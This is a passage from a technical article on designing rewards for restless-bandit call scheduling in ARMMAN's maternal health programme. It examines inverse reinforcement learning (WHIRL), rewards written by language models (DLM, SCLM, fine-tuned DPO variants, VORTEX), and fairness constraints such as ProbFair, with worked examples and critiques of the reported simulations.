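$$\sum_t \sum_i \big[\,a_{i,t}\log \pi_{i,t} + (1-a_{i,t})\log(1-\pi_{i,t})\,\big],$$

and its slope with respect to mother $i$'s gap is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_t b_i(s_{i,t})\,(a_{i,t}-\pi_{i,t}).$$

The cut-off $c$ also moves, but its effect cancels because there are $K$ calls a week both in the records and under the policy. A mother's gap therefore rises if she gets more calls in the altered records than she would under the policy, and falls if she gets fewer.

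Suppose neither mother A nor mother B from the earlier example is listening, there is one call a week, and the altered records split the calls evenly between them. With a gap of 1 each, their indices are 0.491 and 0.082, so the policy favours A. Gradient ascent lowers A's gap to about 0.19 and raises B's to about 1.14, until both indices are 0.093.

B's gap is now six times A's, although the manager did not distinguish between them in the instruction. The larger gap only compensates for B's weaker response to a call.

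### The forecast

Before any real calls change, the manager sees a simulated forecast of what the new policy would do. She can accept the policy, or revise the instruction and try again.

This may be the most useful part of the design. A manager can judge a forecast that high-risk mothers will get more calls far more easily than a table of reward values. She also finds out about a bad result before it affects anyone.

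But she can only object to what the forecast shows, so it needs to include the share of each group that is never served, as well as the group's total calls. Any errors in the estimated transition probabilities also carry over into the forecast.

### What happened in the simulations

Jain and colleagues first compared WHIRL with two older methods on synthetic problems and found it faster and more accurate. Speed matters because a method that treats the whole programme as a single decision problem must handle every combination of the mothers' states, while WHIRL computes indices one mother at a time. These tests measure how well an algorithm solves the fitting problem, so they can't show whether a manager's instruction would help anyone.

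The tests on ARMMAN's data used group-level instructions like the one about risk scores. The groups they favoured received more calls, but listening changed much less, often rising by 1% or less and in one case by 11%.

A rough calculation shows why small gains are unsurprising. Moving 51 calls a week to the 597 high-risk mothers would reach 8.5% of them each week. If each call raised a mother's chance of listening by 10 percentage points, the group's listening rate would rise by about 0.9 points the following week. The rise would be somewhat larger if the effects of calls lasted. The same 51 calls would raise the rate much more in a small group, and the same rise in points would be a larger percentage gain in a group that rarely listened to begin with. Either could explain a figure like 11%, but that is a guess.

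Whether a 1% gain is disappointing depends on the programme's goal. ARMMAN's staff had complained about who was getting the calls, and WHIRL shifted calls to high-risk mothers. But a mother benefits mainly if the call gets her listening again, so this does little for high-risk mothers if their listening barely changes.

Jain and colleagues also tested a version with eight states, each labelled by three binary digits, which can record three yes-or-no facts about a mother, such as whether she listened in each of three weeks. Calls to mothers in state 110 rose, although the instruction didn't call for it. This is a small example of an unintended shift, meaning a change in who benefits along a feature the instruction didn't mention.

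One plausible mechanism is that a mother's index depends on which states a call could move her to. If the algorithm raises the reward for one state, it also raises her index in states from which a call might take her there. With eight states, each mother has seven independent differences between her reward values, so such side effects have more ways to occur.

The extra calls to state 110 may have been harmless, or even welcome. They were visible because the researchers broke the results down by state. A similar shift in a feature that nobody tabulated, such as language, could easily go unnoticed.

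### Why 388 against 7 is not a test of learning

Only 7 high-risk mothers had no chance of a call under the learned reward, compared with 388 under the hand-set one. This difference does not show that an algorithm chooses reward values better than a person does, because the two policies differed in several ways besides who chose the values.

The hand-set reward had four numbers, and the learned reward had 4,254. Changing four numbers that whole groups share can't reorder the mothers within a group, so it couldn't move the 388 mothers above the high-risk mothers who outranked them. With hard selection, the hand-set assignment may have been close to the best achievable with four numbers, because it had already removed the competition from low-risk mothers. An algorithm that learned one pair of values for each group would have the same limitation.

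The training records also matter because calls in them were moved to high-risk mothers at random, which gave WHIRL examples of widely spread calls to imitate. The objective used with the hand-set reward, by contrast, only added up weeks of listening. The count of 7 is good evidence that WHIRL can imitate a spread-out allocation when the spread has been built into its training examples.

Closely imitating one altered record would produce a figure higher than 7. If a computer assigned 71 calls a week at random among the 597 high-risk mothers, about 28% of them, or 168, would get none in ten weeks. For a mother with no calls in the record, the slope above is negative whatever her gap, so gradient ascent would keep lowering it. With 2,127 gaps to fit and only 710 calls to fit them to, the algorithm could easily learn to neglect mothers who got no calls only by chance. Something apparently prevented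 this, possibly averaging over many altered copies, stopping the fit early, or the soft selection rule.

Soft selection could also lower the count without helping anyone much, because even a mother with a 0.5% chance of a call each week would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one call across 60 ten-week runs.

Further simulations could separate these explanations. The last column of this table gives predictions from the two-state model, not results.

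| Missing control | What it would test | High-risk mothers with no chance of a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned values, one pair per risk group, hard selection | Whether learning helps with only four numbers | About 388 or more |
| Hand-set values, soft selection | The effect of the selection rule | Fewer than 388 |
| A formula that sets each high-risk mother's gap | Whether individual values need learning | Close to 0 |
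| A weekly lottery among high-risk mothers | Whether the policy needs a reward at all | 0 |
| The usual reward with a fairness constraint | Whether limits on the allocation work as well | Depends on the constraint |

For the third control, the designer could set each mother's gap to 1 divided by the higher of her two indices at a gap of 1. Every high-risk mother would then have an index of 1 in the state where a call helps her most, and random tie-breaking would give them all a chance of being called. Like learned values that equalise the indices, this discards information about who responds best. It also gives a very large gap to a mother on whom calls have almost no effect, so the designer would have to exclude mothers for whom the effect is below some minimum.

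The lottery is an especially important control because WHIRL's training records already contain one. A programme can spread calls at random among high-risk mothers without rewards or indices, so WHIRL would need to produce more listening than the lottery to justify its added complexity. It might do so, since the altered records keep some of the original policy's choices and the fitted policy can respond when a mother stops listening.

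A lottery can also easily include new mothers, and ARMMAN enrols thousands a month. WHIRL fits reward values to individual women, so including those who enrol later would require fitting again or adding a rule that predicts reward values from facts such as income and schooling.

WHIRL has a practical advantage over the formula and the lottery. A manager can give an instruction about any feature in the records without anyone having to devise a new rule, and the programme can keep ranking mothers by their indices.

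### Many rewards fit the same decisions

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that WHIRL had found the right reward, because many different rewards can make the same observed decisions optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They proposed picking a reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from the alternatives.

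The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every plan equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such a reward is consistent with any behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

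Soft choices carry more information, because they reveal how strongly a planner prefers one action to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains ambiguous in that case. Their planner earns a bonus for randomising, with weight $\lambda$, so she takes every action with some positive probability. For any policy $\pi$ of this kind and any function $v$ of the state, the reward

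$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

makes that policy optimal, with $v(s)$ as the value of being in state $s$. Since $v$ can be anything, infinitely many rewards fit.

Counting the reward's parameters leads to the same conclusion. For one mother with two states and two actions, the reward has four parameters, but her record provides only two numbers, the chance of a call in each state, which leaves two parameters free. A planner might call a mother because the call itself has value or because of the state it leads to, and the planner's choices alone don't show which.

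WHIRL's rewards depend only on the state, which removes most of this freedom. If calling and not calling earn the same immediate reward, the formula gives

$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(1\mid s)}{\pi(0\mid s)} = \gamma\,u(s)\,[\,v(1)-v(0)\,],$$

where $u(s)$ is the effect of a call, as before. The odds of a call therefore determine $v(1)-v(0)$, and with it the reward gap, provided calls have some effect. Only the overall level of the reward stays free. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two state rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant, and treats that remaining ambiguity as harmless.

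This result assumes that the observer knows the exact odds in each state. When records are short and mothers compete for calls, more ambiguity remains, and it can affect who gets a call. In the example with A and B, an even split requires only that B's gap be six times A's. Gaps of 0.19 and 1.14 satisfy this, as do gaps of 1 and 6. Gradient ascent reaches the first pair if both gaps start at 1, and the second if both start at about 5.3.

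Now suppose mother C joins the list. She isn't listening either, and her usual gap of 1 gives her an index of 0.352. The two rewards fit the old records equally well, but they lead to different decisions about C. With the first pair of gaps, A and B have indices of 0.093, so hard selection gives the call to C. With the second pair, their indices are 0.491, so C doesn't get the call.

Records from weeks when A was listening would help settle the matter, because her index is different in that state. Similarly, Cao and colleagues prove that observing their planner pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, can identify the reward up to a constant.

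The ambiguity matters less when the aim is only to imitate someone's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inferred reward then need not be the true one. WHIRL is used for a similar purpose, so any reward that reproduces the altered records is adequate until circumstances change.

The order of priority among mothers can change simply because the programme learns more about them. Suppose A and B have gaps of 1 and 6, and new data show that a call raises B's chance of coming back by 6 percentage points instead of 5. B's index when she isn't listening rises from 0.491 to 0.589, so she moves from a tie with A to ranking above her whenever neither is listening, although nobody has decided to give B priority. Learned rewards may therefore need refitting whenever the programme updates its transition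 estimates.

Skalse and Abate also worry about assumptions about how an expert's reward relates to her decisions. They cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong assumptions about this can cause large errors in the inferred reward. WHIRL assumes that the expert computes Whittle indices and chooses probabilistically, favoring higher ones. But much of the altered record came from a shuffling procedure, which had no reward for WHIRL to recover. The learned values are settings that produce a certain allocation, and a manager shouldn't cite them as evidence that one mother deserves more help than another.

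Choosing the simplest reward that fits would make the values easier to interpret, though it wouldn't prove that they were correct. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the problem as ill-posed and narrows the possibilities by assuming that the reward is sparse or has low rank, meaning roughly that it has few non-zero entries or combines a few basic patterns. For ARMMAN, an algorithm could prefer rewards with few distinct values, or rewards close to the usual 0 and 1, which staff would have a better chance of understanding.

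### Work since 2024

All of WHIRL's results come from simulations, and Jain and colleagues called for more work before deployment. ARMMAN doesn't appear to have adopted it. The 2026 retrospective by Verma and colleagues covers the SAHELI project until it ended in the summer of 2025, and describes a policy with the usual reward and hard top-K selection. Its account of newer research mentions language models that help users steer a restless bandit, a pretrained model for restless bandits, and maternal health work in Uganda, but not WHIRL.

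The closest later work, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), also learns from people's judgements, but it does so by fine-tuning a language model on preferences so that the model writes better reward functions. The paper argues that designers have to keep redoing the reward because public health priorities change. It also warns that goals such as prioritising older people are ambiguous, that the preference data are noisy, and that small datasets make overfitting more likely.

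*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a related method on ARMMAN data, with 2,100 mothers, 210 calls a week and hard top-K selection. Those calls could reach 10% of the mothers each week, about three times the share in Jain and colleagues' simulation, so the number of mothers who never get a call would not be directly comparable between the two studies.

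## Rewards written by language models

A manager can also type a request such as "prioritise older mothers" and have a language model write the reward as a line of code. Like WHIRL, this starts with an instruction about groups, but nobody has to alter past records to match it. The model's code defines which mothers count as older and how much extra reward each week of their listening adds.

### The Decision-Language Model

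Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, built the first such system for restless bandits and tested it in a simulation of ARMMAN's programme. The system, DLM for short, works in rounds:

1. The language model receives the request, a list of facts about each mother (such as her age group and who owns the phone) and instructions for writing the code. It proposes several candidate rewards.
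2. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a calling policy on each candidate, and a simulation runs each policy.
3. A program summarises each simulation by group, for example as the percentage of all weeks of listening that came from mothers aged 51 to 60.
4. The language model reads the summaries and picks the candidate that fits the request best. The next round's prompt includes this candidate as an example to improve on.

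In one run with a request to favour the oldest mothers, the model chose between two candidate rewards. Mothers aged 51 to 60 accounted for 31.65% of the listening under the one it picked and 28.17% under the other.

Behari and colleagues ran two rounds with two candidates in each, using an early version of Google's Gemini Pro. They tried 16 requests on random samples of 48 mothers. To judge the results, they wrote their own reward for each request and computed

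$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{human}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

All three quantities are totals under the human-written reward. $R$ is the total for the policy being scored, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the total for random calls, and $R_{\text{human}}$ is the total for a policy trained on the human-written reward. A policy that scores 0 does no better than random calls, and one that scores 1 matches the policy trained on the human-written reward.

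DLM averaged 0.93, compared with 0.87 without the review step and 0.57 for the usual reward. (The detailed results in the appendix average slightly less, 0.92 and 0.85.) DLM scored at least 0.90 on 11 of the 16 requests. Its lowest score was 0.74, on a request to favour mothers with little education, where the review step lowered the score from 0.78.

Gemini Pro has since gone through several generations, so these scores reflect what a language model could do in 2024. A newer model would probably misread requests less often, but it wouldn't fix the problems with how success is judged.

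### A human-written reward as the standard

A perfect score means that the model did as well as the researchers' hand-set reward, which could itself be a poor one. All 16 requests ask for only a slight preference, but the human-written reward for the request about the oldest mothers has a reward gap of 2.1 for the oldest group and 0.1 for everyone else. One week of listening by one of the oldest mothers therefore counts as much as 21 weeks by anyone else. Behari and colleagues print a reward for the same request in which DLM used gaps of 1.2 and 1. That seems a more natural reading of "slightly", but DLM is scored against the human-written reward.

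If the human-written reward sends all the calls to a few older mothers, a model that reproduces this allocation still gets the highest possible score.

A reward can also score highly while using mostly different features from the human-written one. For a request to favour women without their own phone, DLM's rewards scored 0.97, but they included on average only 17% of the features in the human-written reward, and only 11% of the features that DLM used were in that reward. Behari and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the model may find substitute features that correlate with the right ones. If so, the calls reach many of the intended women, but also other people who share the substitute features.

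### Effects on people the request did not mention

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) examined DLM's choices more closely, using a version that ranks mothers by Whittle index. When they asked it to prioritise low-income mothers, those mothers listened more than under the usual reward, but highly educated mothers listened less. The request didn't mention education, so a manager might never notice this shift.

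The shift happens because the budget for calls is limited. Larger reward gaps for low-income mothers raise the cut-off that everyone else must meet to get a call. Highly educated mothers are less likely to have low incomes, so some of them lose their calls even though the reward has no term for education.

Verma and colleagues measure such shifts with the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as piles of earth. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

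Suppose mothers with low, middle and high education account for these shares of all listening:

| Policy | Low | Middle | High | Distance from the usual policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual reward | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| New reward 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.1 |
| New reward 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |

The first new reward moves 10% of the listening by one level, from middle to low, so the distance is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. The second moves 10% by two levels, from high to low, so the distance is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. For ordered categories, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

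$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} |F_k - G_k|,$$

where $F_k$ and $G_k$ are the shares in the lowest $k$ categories under the two policies. For the second reward, the running totals are 0.3 and 0.7 under the usual policy and 0.4 and 0.8 under the new one, which again gives 0.2.

The distance ignores direction, so a shift of listening towards women with little schooling counts as much as an equal shift away from them, though ARMMAN would probably welcome the first. It also treats the usual allocation as the right one to preserve, although ARMMAN's staff had complained about that allocation. It compares only category totals, so it is the same whether one mother or fifty produced the listening within a category.

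### Requests that name two groups

A request to favour two groups, such as older mothers and low-income mothers, adds another difficulty because the groups compete for the same calls. Candidate rewards differ in which group they help more. A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate would make one group better off without making the other worse off.

DLM sometimes picked a reward on the frontier that strongly favoured one group. In many other cases it picked one that wasn't on the frontier, so another candidate in the same pool was at least as good for both groups and better for one. Some of these choices left one of the named groups worse off than under the usual reward.

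Verma and colleagues propose a remedy called the Social Choice Language Model (SCLM). A language model still writes the candidate rewards, 20 for each request, but no longer makes the final choice. SCLM scores every candidate separately on each aim in the request, then combines the scores using a rule that the manager selects.

The main method of scoring a candidate has DLM write a separate reward for each aim, then simulates the candidate's policy and measures how well it does under each of these rewards. The other method, which takes less computation, uses a language model to read the summaries by group and rate the candidate from 1 to 5.

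The manager can then choose the candidate with the largest sum, the largest product or the largest minimum. The choice can matter even with only three candidates. In this invented example, a score of 1.10 means that a group does 10% better than under the usual reward:

| Candidate | Older mothers | Low-income mothers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1.40 | 0.95 | **2.35** | 1.33 | 0.95 |
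| Y | 1.22 | 1.10 | 2.32 | **1.34** | 1.10 |
| Z | 1.13 | 1.12 | 2.25 | 1.27 | **1.12** |

The sum picks X, which makes low-income mothers worse off. The minimum picks Z, which treats the groups almost equally but gives up most of the gain for older mothers. The product picks Y, in between. (These rules combine scores for whole allocations. The sums and products in hand-set rewards combine the features of one mother.)

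The product works only when scores are positive, as they are in this table. Verma and colleagues define it for positive scores, but they describe their simulated scores as percentage changes, which can be negative. Multiplying two losses of 20% would give a positive number and make a bad candidate look good. They don't explain how they avoid this.

They also prove that small errors in the scores can do only limited damage. Suppose every estimated score $\tilde{s}$ is between $\alpha$ times and $1/\alpha$ times the true score $s$. Let $f$ be the average, the geometric mean or the minimum, which pick the same candidates as the three rules above. Then

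$$f(s_{\text{chosen}}) \ge \alpha f(\tilde{s}_{\text{chosen}}) \ge \alpha f(\tilde{s}_{\text{best}}) \ge \alpha^2 f(s_{\text{best}}).$$

The middle step holds because SCLM chose the candidate with the highest estimated value, and the outer steps apply the limit on the errors. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the chosen reward achieves at least 81% of the best value among the 20 candidates, so the proof does not guarantee a good reward if all 20 are poor.

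### What the Social Choice Language Model achieved

Verma and colleagues simulated 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. The total of 2,520 calls was enough to phone every mother once, so calls were much less scarce than in Jain and colleagues' simulation.

The researchers took the mothers' chances of listening without a call from ARMMAN's records. Because those records contain so few calls, they made up the effects of a call, as a weighted combination of age, income and education plus random noise. They used one set of weights that made the features roughly equal in importance, one that made age dominate, and one that made education dominate.

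These choices affect the size of the unintended shifts. If educated mothers respond far better to calls, the usual policy gives them many calls, so they can lose many when the manager favours other mothers. Nobody knows whether the real mothers in ARMMAN's programme differ in this way. The simulation can therefore compare methods of choosing a reward, but it can't predict how large the shifts would be in practice.

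The figures below are the average changes in listening for 12 requests that each named two groups. The "worse-off group" is whichever of the two did worse.

| Method | Sum for the two groups | Worse-off group | Sum, wider groups | Worse-off group, wider groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLM | +6.2% | −5.3% | −0.5% | −6.5% |
| SCLM, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% | +10.6% | −1.2% |
| SCLM, product | +20.6% | +2.1% | +10.2% | −1.6% |
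| SCLM, minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% | +7.9% | +0.3% |

(SCLM used the simulated scores here. With a language model's ratings and the sum rule, the first two figures were only +8.7% and −6.5%.)

In the first two columns, each group includes only its most extreme category, so "low income" means the lowest of seven income brackets. In the last two columns, each group includes its two most extreme categories, and only the minimum rule left the worse-off group slightly ahead on average. With three categories, Verma and colleagues found negative changes under every method.

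Part of the reason is that three categories can cover most of the mothers, and favouring some groups reduced listening overall. But the difference between the columns suggests that the rewards helped the poorest, oldest or least educated mothers partly by disadvantaging women in the next category. For example, a request to help low-income mothers could easily leave a woman in the second-lowest income bracket worse off.

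Verma and colleagues then tried to prevent unintended shifts, using these 12 requests and six that each named one group. They added an instruction to keep the distribution unchanged for every feature the request didn't mention. They gave DLM this instruction in words. For SCLM, they made it an extra aim, scored candidates on it by the earth mover's distance, and used the sum rule.

| Method | Instruction to avoid shifts | Gain to the favoured groups (summed %) | Unintended shift |
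| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLM | No | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| DLM | Yes | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| SCLM | No | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| SCLM | Yes | 15.4 | 0.099 |

Between the first row and the last, the gain more than doubles and the shift falls by two thirds, but those rows differ in both method and instruction. Without the instruction, SCLM shifted listening slightly more than DLM did. It shifted listening less than DLM only when it measured the shifts and counted them in the choice. Telling the language model to avoid shifts hardly reduced them and eliminated the gain.

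The fall to 0.099 is less impressive than it looks, because SCLM chose rewards partly by the measure reported in the table, using the same simulated populations. It would be fairer to choose the reward using one set of estimated transition probabilities and measure the shift using another.

Oddly, the gain also rose from 13.1 to 15.4 when SCLM had an extra aim. If both versions chose from the same 20 candidates, the extra aim could only have lowered the score that SCLM was designed to maximise. The reported gain is in a different measure, listening in the most extreme category, which must not match that score very well. Chance could also explain some of the rise, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.9.

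Favouring these groups reduced total listening by 6.2% under DLM and 5.4% under SCLM, compared with the usual reward. When SCLM also scored candidates on total listening, the loss shrank to 3.9%, but the gain to the favoured groups dropped to 8.9. A version that scored the named groups, the shifts and the total had a gain of 11.5 and a loss of about 3.9%.

### Fine-tuned reward writers

DLM has to simulate every candidate reward for each new request, which takes longer as the number of mothers grows. It also works best with a large commercial model, and a charity may not want to send sensitive data to one. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* instead fine-tunes a small open model, Phi-3 Mini, to write a good reward in one attempt.

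The training data consist of 9,500 pairs of rewards for 190 requests. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared the simulated results of each pair ten times, which gives an estimate $q$ of the probability that the first reward is better. The standard training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the model more likely to write the preferred reward of each pair. The paper's variant, DPO-PRO, assumes that $q$ may be wrong and trains on the least favourable value within a set range. If the model already leans towards the first reward, that value is

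$$\hat{p} = \max\{0,\ q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\},$$

where $\rho$ sets the width of the range. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a judge who preferred the first reward six times out of ten, $\hat{p}$ is about 0.45, so training pushes the model slightly towards the second reward. If the judge preferred the first nine times out of ten, $\hat{p}$ is about 0.81 and the preference survives.

The researchers scored the resulting policies with human-written rewards from Behari and colleagues. DLM, running on the newer Gemini 2.0, earned 6,073 on average, compared with 5,465 for standard DPO and 5,797 for the best version of DPO-PRO. A small model can therefore come within about 5% of a much larger one, at least by the researchers' own standard.

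The evidence that DPO-PRO handles unreliable judgements well is weaker. When the researchers flipped 30% of the preferences in the training data, every fine-tuned model earned more reward than before. They suggest that the added noise may have stopped the models from fitting quirks in the data. They also acknowledge that the original judgements were very noisy, so perhaps flipping some of them removed little useful information.

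An earlier version of the work, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, found a different pattern with a larger model, Llama 3 8B. With the original preferences, a language-model judge preferred the policies from standard DPO to the reference policies 55.0% of the time, compared with 35.3% for DPO-PRO. After the researchers flipped 30% of the preferences, standard DPO's win rate fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO's rose to 63.9%. Robust training might explain why DPO-PRO loses less when the data get worse, but not why its win rate would nearly double.

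Skipping the simulation saves time but removes the forecast that could show which groups would lose out. A programme would still need to simulate the effects of the finished reward before using it.

### Code that leaves the ranking unchanged

The index formula is a quick way to check any reward that a language model writes. The index depends only on the gap between the rewards for listening and not listening, so a bonus that a mother earns either way does not affect her priority.

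Both fine-tuning papers include rewards that fail this check. For a request to favour young and elderly mothers, the fine-tuned model's reward is $s$, which is 1 if the mother is listening and 0 if not, plus 3 points if she is in one of the chosen age groups. She gets the 3 points whether or not she is listening, so the reward gap between the two states is 1 for every mother, and the calls are the same as under the usual reward. The printed code may be missing an $s$ because of an editing error. But neither paper compares its models with the usual reward, so readers can't tell from the results whether the rewards changed the calls as intended.

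The same printed rewards also add points for having little education, which was not part of the request. If the missing $s$ is only a printing error, the added points would be an unintended shift written directly into the code.

Verma and colleagues report a similar case from DLM. For a request to favour highly educated mothers, one candidate reward subtracted points according to a mother's schooling and ignored whether she listened. The review step worked here, as the language model rejected this candidate after seeing the simulated results. But the candidate it chose instead rewarded listening only by graduates. Women with postgraduate degrees, the most educated group, got a flat reward whether or not they listened.

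*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps the usual reward and has the language model write only an addition to it. Xiong and Tambe argue that replacing the whole reward, as DLM and SCLM do, puts the programme's original goal at risk. VORTEX compares the results of successive rounds, describes the differences in words, and uses that description as feedback to revise the prompt for the next addition. In one illustration, coverage of the favoured group rises from 22.0% to 27.5% while the original objective falls from 82.4 to 80.7. The feedback then recommends a larger bonus for patients under 25 and a smaller one for those over 60.

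Xiong and Tambe report that VORTEX met coverage goals better than the methods they compared it with, while still performing well on the original objective. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, it converges to a Pareto-optimal balance between the two. Their criticism is less convincing for SCLM, which can include total listening among its objectives.

Their equation for the new reward adds a term that depends only on a person's features. As written, this term is another constant, so it can't change who gets served. It would affect that choice if the planner earned it only when serving that person. In the two-state model, a planner who earns a bonus of $h$ for each call loses $h$ by not calling, so a payment of $m$ for not calling is worth only $m-h$. The mother's index therefore rises by exactly $h$ in both states.

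A bonus adds to the index, whereas a larger reward gap multiplies it. Suppose mother B has the favoured feature and mother A doesn't, and neither is listening. A bonus of 0.42 would raise B's index from 0.082 to 0.502, just above A's 0.491. It would also raise the index of a mother on whom calls have no effect from 0 to 0.42, placing her above many mothers whom a call would help. A larger reward gap would leave her index at zero.

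### The count that is missing

Behari and colleagues, Verma and colleagues and the two fine-tuning papers report scores, listening totals or win rates, but not the share of people who were never served. Xiong and Tambe define a preference in terms of each group's share of the people served, which also wouldn't show how many members of a favoured group were never served.

The number would be especially informative for Verma and colleagues' simulation, which had enough calls to phone every mother once, so any mother who never got a call missed out because of the ranking. SCLM could also add this count as an aim, for example by scoring each candidate on the percentage of low-income mothers who get at least one call.

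That would help only if some of the candidates spread the calls more widely. In this simulation, the language model can use five age groups, seven income brackets and seven levels of education, 245 combinations in all. It could therefore move calls from low-income graduates to low-income women who can't read, which a single pair of values for all low-income mothers couldn't do. But mothers with the same combination always have the same reward gap, so no reward written from those features could change how they rank against each other.

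## Fairness constraints and equity objectives in place of new reward values

A designer who wants mother B to get a call can leave B's reward as it is and either require the policy to call everyone now and then, or make the objective depend on how listening is spread across mothers as well as on the total.

### Why the index can't guarantee a turn

One simple idea is a bonus that grows with every week a mother goes without a call. Herlihy and colleagues explain why this can encourage turn-taking but not guarantee it. Whittle's method computes each mother's index separately, but whether she gets a call depends on how many others rank above her, so a bonus that lifts her into the top 71 one week may be too small the next.

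The designer could make the bonus very large when a mother reaches a deadline. But every mother has the same bonus, so if 100 of them reach their deadlines in a week with 71 calls, they all tie and 29 miss out. To prevent this, the planner would have to look ahead at everyone's deadlines and call some mothers early. The mothers' problems would then depend on one another, but the index is meant to let the planner solve them separately.

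Herlihy and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random pairs of arms competing for one service a day. In 515 of the pairs, one arm outranked the other in every possible situation, as A outranks B.

### A minimum number of calls

Li and Varakantham leave the index unchanged but require the planner to serve each arm at least $\eta$ times in any window of $L$ periods. The planner still ranks arms by index, but an arm about to miss the minimum replaces the lowest-ranked arm in the top $K$.

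They prove that waiting until the last permitted moment is optimal under certain conditions on the transition probabilities. The proof covers arms whose state the planner sees only when she serves them, so the value of serving an arm can grow while she waits. In ARMMAN's model, the planner sees every week whether B is listening, and B's index doesn't rise while she waits.

A minimum level of service has to fit the budget. Li and Varakantham ran one test with 100 arms, ten services per period and a minimum of two services per arm in each window. With windows of 30 or 50 periods, their method did better than random or short-sighted selection. With a window of 15, its performance fell sharply, which they attribute to a strict constraint. But no policy could have met that constraint, because two services for each of 100 arms takes 200 services and 15 periods supply only 150.

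ARMMAN could not guarantee every eligible mother a call in a ten-week programme. At 71 calls a week, calling all 2,127 of them once would take 30 weeks. Calling each of the 597 high-risk mothers once would take just over eight weeks and use 84% of the programme's calls.

Li and Varakantham note that the rule can also apply to a region or community as a whole. A planner could satisfy that version by calling the same woman in the group every time, so it doesn't protect individual members from neglect.

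### A minimum chance of a call

Herlihy and colleagues' method, ProbFair, guarantees each mother a minimum chance of a call each week instead of guaranteeing her a call. Her chance, $q$, stays the same from week to week and lies between a floor $\ell$ and a ceiling $u$. The mothers' chances add up to the budget $K$, so the floor can be at most $K/N$, where $N$ is the number of mothers.

To choose the chances, ProbFair works out how much each mother would listen in the long run. With weekly chance $q$, her chance of listening next week from state $s$ is

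$$e_s(q) = (1-q)\,p(s,0) + q\,p(s,1),$$

and her long-run share of weeks spent listening is

$$f(q) = \frac{e_0(q)}{e_0(q) + 1 - e_1(q)}.$$

ProbFair maximises the sum of these shares. Each extra call adds less than the one before for some mothers and more for others. Mother A listens in 40% of weeks with no calls, 58% with a call in half the weeks, and 71% with a call every week. Mother D, who responds well only while she is listening, listens in 14%, 25%, and 44% of weeks at the same call rates. Herlihy and colleagues prove that each arm's curve bends in only one direction, so the algorithm can sort people into these two types.

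Standard methods can divide calls among people with diminishing returns. Among people with increasing returns, the best division gives everyone except at most one person either the minimum or the maximum chance of a call. If two people were in between, shifting a little of one's chance to the other would raise the total return. ProbFair tries many ways of splitting the budget between the two groups and keeps the best. The result is provably close to the best possible with fixed chances, but people with increasing returns still get either frequent service or the bare minimum.

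The planner has to turn these probabilities into exactly $K$ calls. Separate coin flips would sometimes produce too many, so ProbFair takes two mothers at a time and shifts probability between them. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, then three times out of eight the first ends up with 0.8 and the second with 0, and otherwise the reverse. Each keeps her original probability on average. Repeating this leaves exactly $K$ mothers with a probability of 1.

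Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated arms with 20 services a day for 180 days. They compared it with rules that reserve some services for people who haven't yet had their minimum and otherwise follow the index. The table includes the best of these rules, which places the reserved services at random within each interval. Unevenness is the earth mover's distance between the number of services people got and an equal share, scaled so that the index policy scores 100.

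| Policy | Minimum services per person | Share of the index policy's benefit | Unevenness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProbFair | 10 | 88.7% | 81.8 |
| Index with reserved services | 10 | 90.8% | 74.1 |
| ProbFair | 18 | 80.8% | 60.0 |
| Index with reserved services | 18 | 81.5% | 52.7 |
| Everyone in turn | 36 | 57.0% | 0 |

(ProbFair's minimums are expected numbers.)

A minimum of 18 commits half of all services in advance, yet both methods kept about four fifths of the benefit. ProbFair did worse than the simpler rule on both measures at both minimums. Its advantages are that it is proven near-optimal among policies with fixed chances of service and that it provides a chance of service every day.

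Herlihy and colleagues also simulated patients with sleep apnoea, who repeatedly stop breathing during sleep. They are treated with a machine that keeps the airway open with pressurised air, and they benefit only if they wear it consistently. A patient was in the good state on any night they used the machine for at least four hours. The researchers built ten groups of 100 patients, varying the proportion prone to giving up. On average, ProbFair kept 79.8% of the index policy's benefit, with an unevenness of 59.7. The results relative to the index policy changed little as the proportion of patients prone to giving up rose.

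### What a floor costs A, B and C

The three-mother example shows why a floor reduces total listening. With one call a week, the index policy adds 0.36 weeks of listening per calendar week across the three mothers, compared with no calls. The last column of the table below gives the share of this gain that each rule keeps in the long run.

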